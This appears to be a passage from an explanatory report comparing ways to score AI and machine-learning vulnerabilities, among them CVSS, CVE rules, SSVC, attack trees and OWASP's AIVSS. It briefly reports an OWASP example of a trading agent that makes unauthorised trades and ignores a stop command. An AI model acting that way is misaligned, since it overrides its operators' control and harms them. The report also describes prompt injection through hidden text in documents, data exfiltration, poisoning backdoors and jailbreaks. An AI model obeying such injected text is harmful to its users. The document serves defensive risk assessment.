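These answers give an exploitability of 3.887 and a loss of 0.8064, the same loss as for Microsoft's Copilot flaw. The score before the cap is 1.08 × (5.758 + 3.887) = 10.42, so the published score of 10.0 is correct. If scope were unchanged, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.177, and the score would be 5.177 + 3.887 = 9.064, which rounds up to 9.1.

Both results are Critical, so the choice of scope alone doesn't explain why the score looks too high. The assumed use matters more. In the table below, the attack always arrives over a network, has low complexity and requires no user interaction.

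| Scope | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | High | High | 10.0 |
| Unchanged | High | High | 9.1 |
| Changed | High | None | 8.6 |
| Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | None | 5.3 |

The last row would suit a photo sorter that files a dog under "cats". The first row suits a self-driving car, but CVSS 3.1 has no metric for injury, so it scores a car crash the same way as a server that stops responding. Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, adds a supplementary safety metric that does not change the base score.

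Spring and colleagues thought a score of 10.0 was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other flaws. They were unsure whether the flaw was exceptionally bad or CVSS was the wrong tool, but they suspected CVSS, partly because people had already complained about how it handled medical devices, robots and industrial control systems. A simpler explanation is that an algorithm has no "reasonable worst case", because it has no particular use. Anyone who scores a general-purpose component has this problem, but it is worse for gradient descent, which can train a model for almost anything, than for a software library, which has a limited set of functions.

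### Whether a class of algorithms can have a CVE

The score would matter less if the notice could never receive a CVE identifier, because an identifier can affect whether an organization has to patch a flaw. Spring and colleagues explain that people usually read US government rules about patching "known" vulnerabilities as referring to the NVD, which lists only flaws with a CVE. Many companies have similar patching deadlines.

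They concluded that the notice seemed to deserve an identifier under the 2020 CVE rules. The rules let an assigning organisation count a report as a vulnerability if it violated a product's security policy or had a negative impact. A flaw in a shared specification received one identifier, rather than one for each product, if nobody could implement the specification safely. Training by gradient descent met this condition because nobody knew a secure way to do it, unlike floating-point arithmetic, whose errors programmers know how to handle safely. MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints, had already received a CVE for a weakness in its design.

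Several of the centre's analysts still disagreed. They argued that nobody is responsible for gradient descent in the way a standards body is responsible for MD5, and that many trained models never receive input from an attacker. An identifier would also start deadlines for a repair that doesn't exist. They preferred to treat the notice as describing a weakness, a general type of mistake of which individual vulnerabilities are examples. MITRE's list of weaknesses already had an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial perturbations badly. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

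Spring and colleagues also considered giving CVE identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two public person-detection models. A notice about those models could give practical advice, such as using infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. But every released model would have at least one open CVE, probably with a score above 9.0, and researchers might stop sharing models to avoid the stigma. They expected no more than several hundred such identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019.

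The analysts' position is stronger because an identifier helps people find affected products and check that they have installed a fix. An identifier for a particular model in a particular product could serve both purposes, but one for gradient descent would serve neither.

#### The current rules

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, tend to support the same view. Their definition of a vulnerability begins with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". The notice describes the weakness, and a car that misreads altered signs would be an instance. The definition then includes the older wording about violating a security policy, so it doesn't completely rule out an identifier for the algorithm.

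Four other rules affect ML, although none mentions it by name:

- Behaviour without a security impact should not count. Examples of an impact include greater access for the attacker, lower availability, or another violation of security policy.
- Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
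- Physical attacks should not count unless the product has a feature, supported claim or policy that defends against them.
- A product that someone has modified to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor, may count.

Under the second rule, one reworded message that gets past a spam filter is not a vulnerability, but a method that gets most junk mail through might be if it shows that the filter is fundamentally ineffective. The third rule would probably exclude the sticker on the stop sign, unless the carmaker had claimed that its cars could cope with altered signs. The fourth rule allows an identifier for a backdoored model, which no longer has a row in Microsoft's AI table.

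The CVE Program deliberately opened the way for AI. Notes from a CVE Program workshop (2024) describe the rules as technology-neutral and add "Open season on cloud! And AI!" The details have taken longer to settle. The programme's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from the following months record that a working group was drafting a document on the programme's position on AI flaws. Other CVE Program minutes record that the group had also prepared a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI.

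Much of the CVE Program's recent attention has gone to flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Participants at a July 2026 conference on AI supported more work on data standards and processes but reached no clear consensus on wider changes, according to the programme's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). In guidance for companies whose models find flaws, the programme advises against assigning an identifier if the vulnerable set-up is unsupported or has no real security relevance. Applying that advice to gradient descent would again mean focusing on particular uses of it.

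### Do the scores distinguish between attacks?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS, DREAD, SSVC (a decision tree) and OWASP's risk rating method (which combines likelihood and impact) on 56 published attacks on language models. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types: two kinds of jailbreak, prompt injection, evasion, membership inference, model extraction and poisoning.

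Scoring the attacks by hand would have taken too long, so they used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI to rate each attack on every factor. They averaged the three ratings, rounded the result to the nearest unit and reviewed the models' reasoning. To measure how much the ratings varied across attacks, they divided the standard deviation by the mean for numeric scales and used entropy for categories. Entropy is zero when every attack gets the same answer and, for a question with two possible answers, peaks at 1 bit when the attacks split evenly.

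The ratings varied little. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many factors, particularly those with fixed answers such as CVSS's, are poorly suited to these attacks. More general factors distinguished better between the attacks.

The method could have produced some of this result. Averaging hides disagreement among the models. If the three models rate one attack 9, 5 and 4 and another 4, 6 and 8, both attacks average 6, although the models' ratings of the two attacks differ by 5, 1 and 4 points. Averages are also hard to interpret for categories, since there is nothing halfway between "user interaction" and "no user interaction". A model with little information about an attack may also default to a middling rating.

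Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the method on nine conventional flaws with published ratings. The models matched 66 of the 68 CVSS answers but only 27 of the 36 SSVC answers. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, but their two examples, both flaws that attackers now exploit less, account for only two of the nine SSVC differences. One of the two CVSS errors was serious. For CVE-2019-9042, the models answered that the attacker needed no privileges rather than high privileges, which raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The close match on the other CVSS answers may overstate the models' skill, because all nine flaws date from 2014 to 2019 and the published scores may have been in the models' training data.

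Even perfect assessors might have found little variation. Most attacks on a hosted language model arrive over a network, so they should have the same attack vector. The study also has no comparison group, such as 56 flaws in web applications, to show whether the low variation is specific to AI. Most importantly, the researchers scored attack techniques, whereas CVSS is meant for flaws in products. A prompt injection has no definite impact until someone specifies what the model can read and do. The study is therefore a good reason not to score techniques in the abstract, but weak evidence that CVSS fails for a flaw in a particular assistant.

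### SSVC: a decision instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numeric score. An assessor answers a few questions, and the tree maps the answers to an action. Spring and colleagues expected SSVC to adapt to ML more easily than CVSS, though Spring was also SSVC's lead author.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) with four questions. Analysts ask whether anyone has exploited the flaw or published a working example, whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether the attack gives partial or total control of the component or its information, and how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four outcomes, which from least to most urgent are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track means fixing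 the flaw in the normal update cycle, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible.

| Flaw | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Mission and well-being | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24307 in Copilot | None | No | Total | Low or medium | Track |
| The same flaw, where much depends on Copilot | None | No | Total | High | Track* |
| Forced misclassification in a photo sorter | Working example | Yes | Partial | Low | Track |
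| Forced misclassification in a self-driving car | Working example | Yes | Partial | High | Attend |
| The same, once attackers use it | Active | Yes | Partial | High | Act |

CISA published the first three SSVC answers for the Copilot flaw, and each organisation supplies the fourth. The mild outcome is consistent with Microsoft's CVSS score of 9.3, because CVSS rates a flaw's severity while SSVC helps organisations decide what to do about it. In June 2026, EPSS, a system that predicts exploitation, estimated a 0.8% chance of an attack in the next 30 days. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers.

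SSVC treats the misclassification flaw differently in the photo sorter and the car, while worst-case CVSS scoring gives it 10.0 in both. SSVC also saves work when there are too many flaws to study closely. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted an average of 174 new CVEs a day in the first months of 2026, up from 132 a day in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

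SSVC depends on known exploitation, which is a weakness for ML because poisoning can go unnoticed. When it does, the assessor rates exploitation as "none" and the flaw stays near the bottom of the priority list.

### Scores built for machine learning

#### Weights from experts

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) replaced the CVSS weights with ones from eight experts in security and adversarial ML. The weights were set using the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two attributes at a time. The experts typically judged which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to get, and by how much.

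Suppose an expert judges the model file twice as hard to obtain as the training data, and the training data three times as hard as access to a sensor. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To be consistent, the expert should also judge the model file six times as hard to obtain as sensor access. If the answers were too inconsistent, Bitton and colleagues asked the expert to revise them. Grouping the attributes reduces the number of comparisons. Twenty attributes would need 190, but four groups of five need only 46 (40 within the groups and six between them).

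An attack's severity is the weighted average of its attributes, and requirements that are difficult to meet lower it. The experts agreed well (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). They gave the highest severity to model extraction through queries and to some evasion attacks that need only the model's final answers. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact because the attacker needs write access to the training set.

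That ranking is nearly the reverse of Microsoft's in 2019, which rated targeted poisoning Critical and most model extraction Moderate. The two differ mainly because the experts gave more weight to what the attacker needs than to the damage. But anyone with an email account can add to the spam filter's training set. The access an attack needs depends on the system, so a fixed penalty for poisoning is wrong wherever the public supplies the data. Bitton and colleagues partly address this by adding ML attacks to a tool that maps an attacker's possible routes through a particular network.

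#### Attack trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, also score paths through a system instead of single flaws. They accept Mansour Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS does not distinguish well between individual attacks on language models, but argue that it can still distinguish between complete paths. Their example is a hospital assistant that reads health records and answers questions from patients and staff.

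One method builds an attack tree for each of the attacker's goals and gives every step the CVSS exploitability score of a similar known vulnerability. Where the attacker has a choice of steps, it uses the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest step. Where the attacker needs every step, it uses the lowest score. It adds the impact once, at the goal.

For harmful medical advice through prompt injection, the attacker first needs a way to control what reaches the model.

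| Way in | Exploitability | After the suggested defences |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the user's computer | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Steal the user's login | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Intercept the connection | 2.22 | Not used in the example below |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Not used in the example below |

The easiest way in and the injection itself each score 3.89 for exploitability. Adding 3.60 to that score for a high loss of integrity gives 7.5, or High. Protecting only the user's computer would leave the next-easiest routes, which score 2.84, and lower the total to 6.5. The tree can therefore be used to estimate the effect of a single defence.

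Two of the rules are questionable. The first rates the injection's complexity as low or high depending on which rating most of the ways in have, and a tie counts as high. Suppose the hospital adds three more ways in, all of high complexity, so that there are now four of each. The injection's exploitability falls to 2.22 and the total score to 5.9, even though attackers have more ways in. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but it lowers the score.

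The second problem is that every prompt injection in this tree begins with one of the five ways in. This fits an attacker who types the hostile text, but a stranger can skip all five by hiding the text in a document that the assistant will read. Better login security would therefore lower the calculated score without stopping that attack. An analyst could fix this by adding "send the user a document" as a sixth way in.

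#### AIVSS

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. The current version, 0.8, came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's freedom to act makes an ordinary flaw more severe. A flaw in a program that only displays a calendar is less dangerous than the same flaw in an agent that can also send mail and spend money.

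The calculation has four parts:

1. The assessor finds the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score.
2. The assessor rates ten features of the agent that could amplify the damage, which produce an Agentic AI Risk Score.
3. A threat multiplier adjusts for the threat.
4. A mitigation factor adjusts for the defences in place.

According to the security company Spektion, the final AIVSS severity is meant to reflect what the agent can do and access in its own environment. This is an advantage over a CVSS base score. But AIVSS still starts from that base score, so an assessor who can't decide whether a manipulated answer is a loss of integrity has the same difficulty.

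Combining the parts is also mathematically doubtful, because the step from 2 to 5 on the CVSS scale need not represent the same increase in severity as the step from 4 to 7. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool based on the system, points this out and therefore sorts scores into groups instead of doing arithmetic on them. OWASP's own document includes a caveat about the same problem.

OWASP also covers events that most bug bars would exclude. In one of its examples, a trading agent misunderstands an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores the command to stop. The loss could be enormous, even though there is no attacker. Listing such failures alongside data leaks gives a company a fuller picture of its risks.

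#### Proposals without a settled formula

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) argues that a fixed score goes out of date as a model learns, and that CVSS misses indirect harm such as worse decisions. It suggests rescoring flaws when a model's behaviour changes. This is sensible for the spam filter, because the mail service retrains it regularly.

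Their sample record shows why a severity score needs a method. It rates membership inference against Google's and Amazon's prediction services 9.0, or Critical, with no calculation. The training data in the record are a public collection of handwritten digits, so learning that a particular image was used for training would harm nobody. Under CVSS 3.1, an attack that needs an account and considerable preparation would score 3.1 for a low loss of confidentiality and 5.3 for a high one.

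*CORTEX* is the most complex of these proposals, with five layers. It combines likelihood and impact, adjusts for context, regulation, technical exposure, deployment and remaining risk, then runs simulations to estimate how much the score might vary. Its 29 groups of vulnerabilities come from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, a broader factual basis than most proposals have. But because it makes so many adjustments, two people who get different scores may struggle to find out why.

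### Scores and bug bars compared

The five findings used earlier to compare Microsoft's rules can also be scored with CVSS 3.1. The answers in the third column are reasonable choices, but not the only ones.

| Finding | Microsoft's current rules | Main CVSS answers | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out private files without a click | Critical | No account; scope changed; high loss of confidentiality | 8.6 (High) |
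| An outsider confirms that a letter was in the training data | Moderate | Account needed; high complexity; low loss of confidentiality | 3.1 (Low) |
| A sticker makes the classifier misread a stop sign | Content-related issue | Physical attack; scope changed; high loss of integrity and availability | 7.3 (High) |
| Poisoned photographs plant a backdoor | No row | High complexity; scope changed; high loss of integrity | 6.8 (Medium) |
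| A customer copies the classifier's weights | Critical | Account needed; high loss of confidentiality | 6.5 (Medium) |

Both methods rate the leaked files as the worst finding, but they differ on most of the others. CVSS rates the sticker as more severe than the copied weights, which is the right order if the sticker can cause a crash.

**Consistency.** A bug bar works well when a flaw clearly belongs in one row, but fails when no row fits, as with the backdoor. CVSS always gives a score, but its apparent precision can create false confidence. The difference between 8.9 and 9.0 may decide whether a customer installs an update this week, yet one debatable answer can move a score by more than a point. CVSS 4.0 is closer to a bug bar because it replaces the old formula with 270 groups of answer combinations, which experts have ranked, and bases the score on the group.

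A company can build its own circumstances into a bug bar, as Microsoft does with its labels for sensitive data. The CVSS base score deliberately leaves such circumstances out so that it means the same to every reader. Customers can adjust the score with CVSS's environmental metrics, but someone has to do this for each flaw and each system. For a model that many companies use for different purposes, this adjustment matters more than the base score.

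**Ease of dispute.** CVSS has the clearer advantage here, provided the assessor publishes the metric values along with the score. Anyone could see that Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about integrity in the Copilot flaw. By contrast, when Microsoft ranked SearchLeak Critical even though it needed a click, outsiders could only guess which rule it had applied.

Neither method determines whether a model's bad behaviour is a vulnerability. Suppose anyone can jailbreak a public chatbot without an account. The CVSS score is 0 if the assessor rates the integrity impact as "none", but 5.3 if the assessor rates it as "low" because the model broke its maker's rules. A bug bar can settle this question for every such report with one written rule, while under CVSS each assessor decides.
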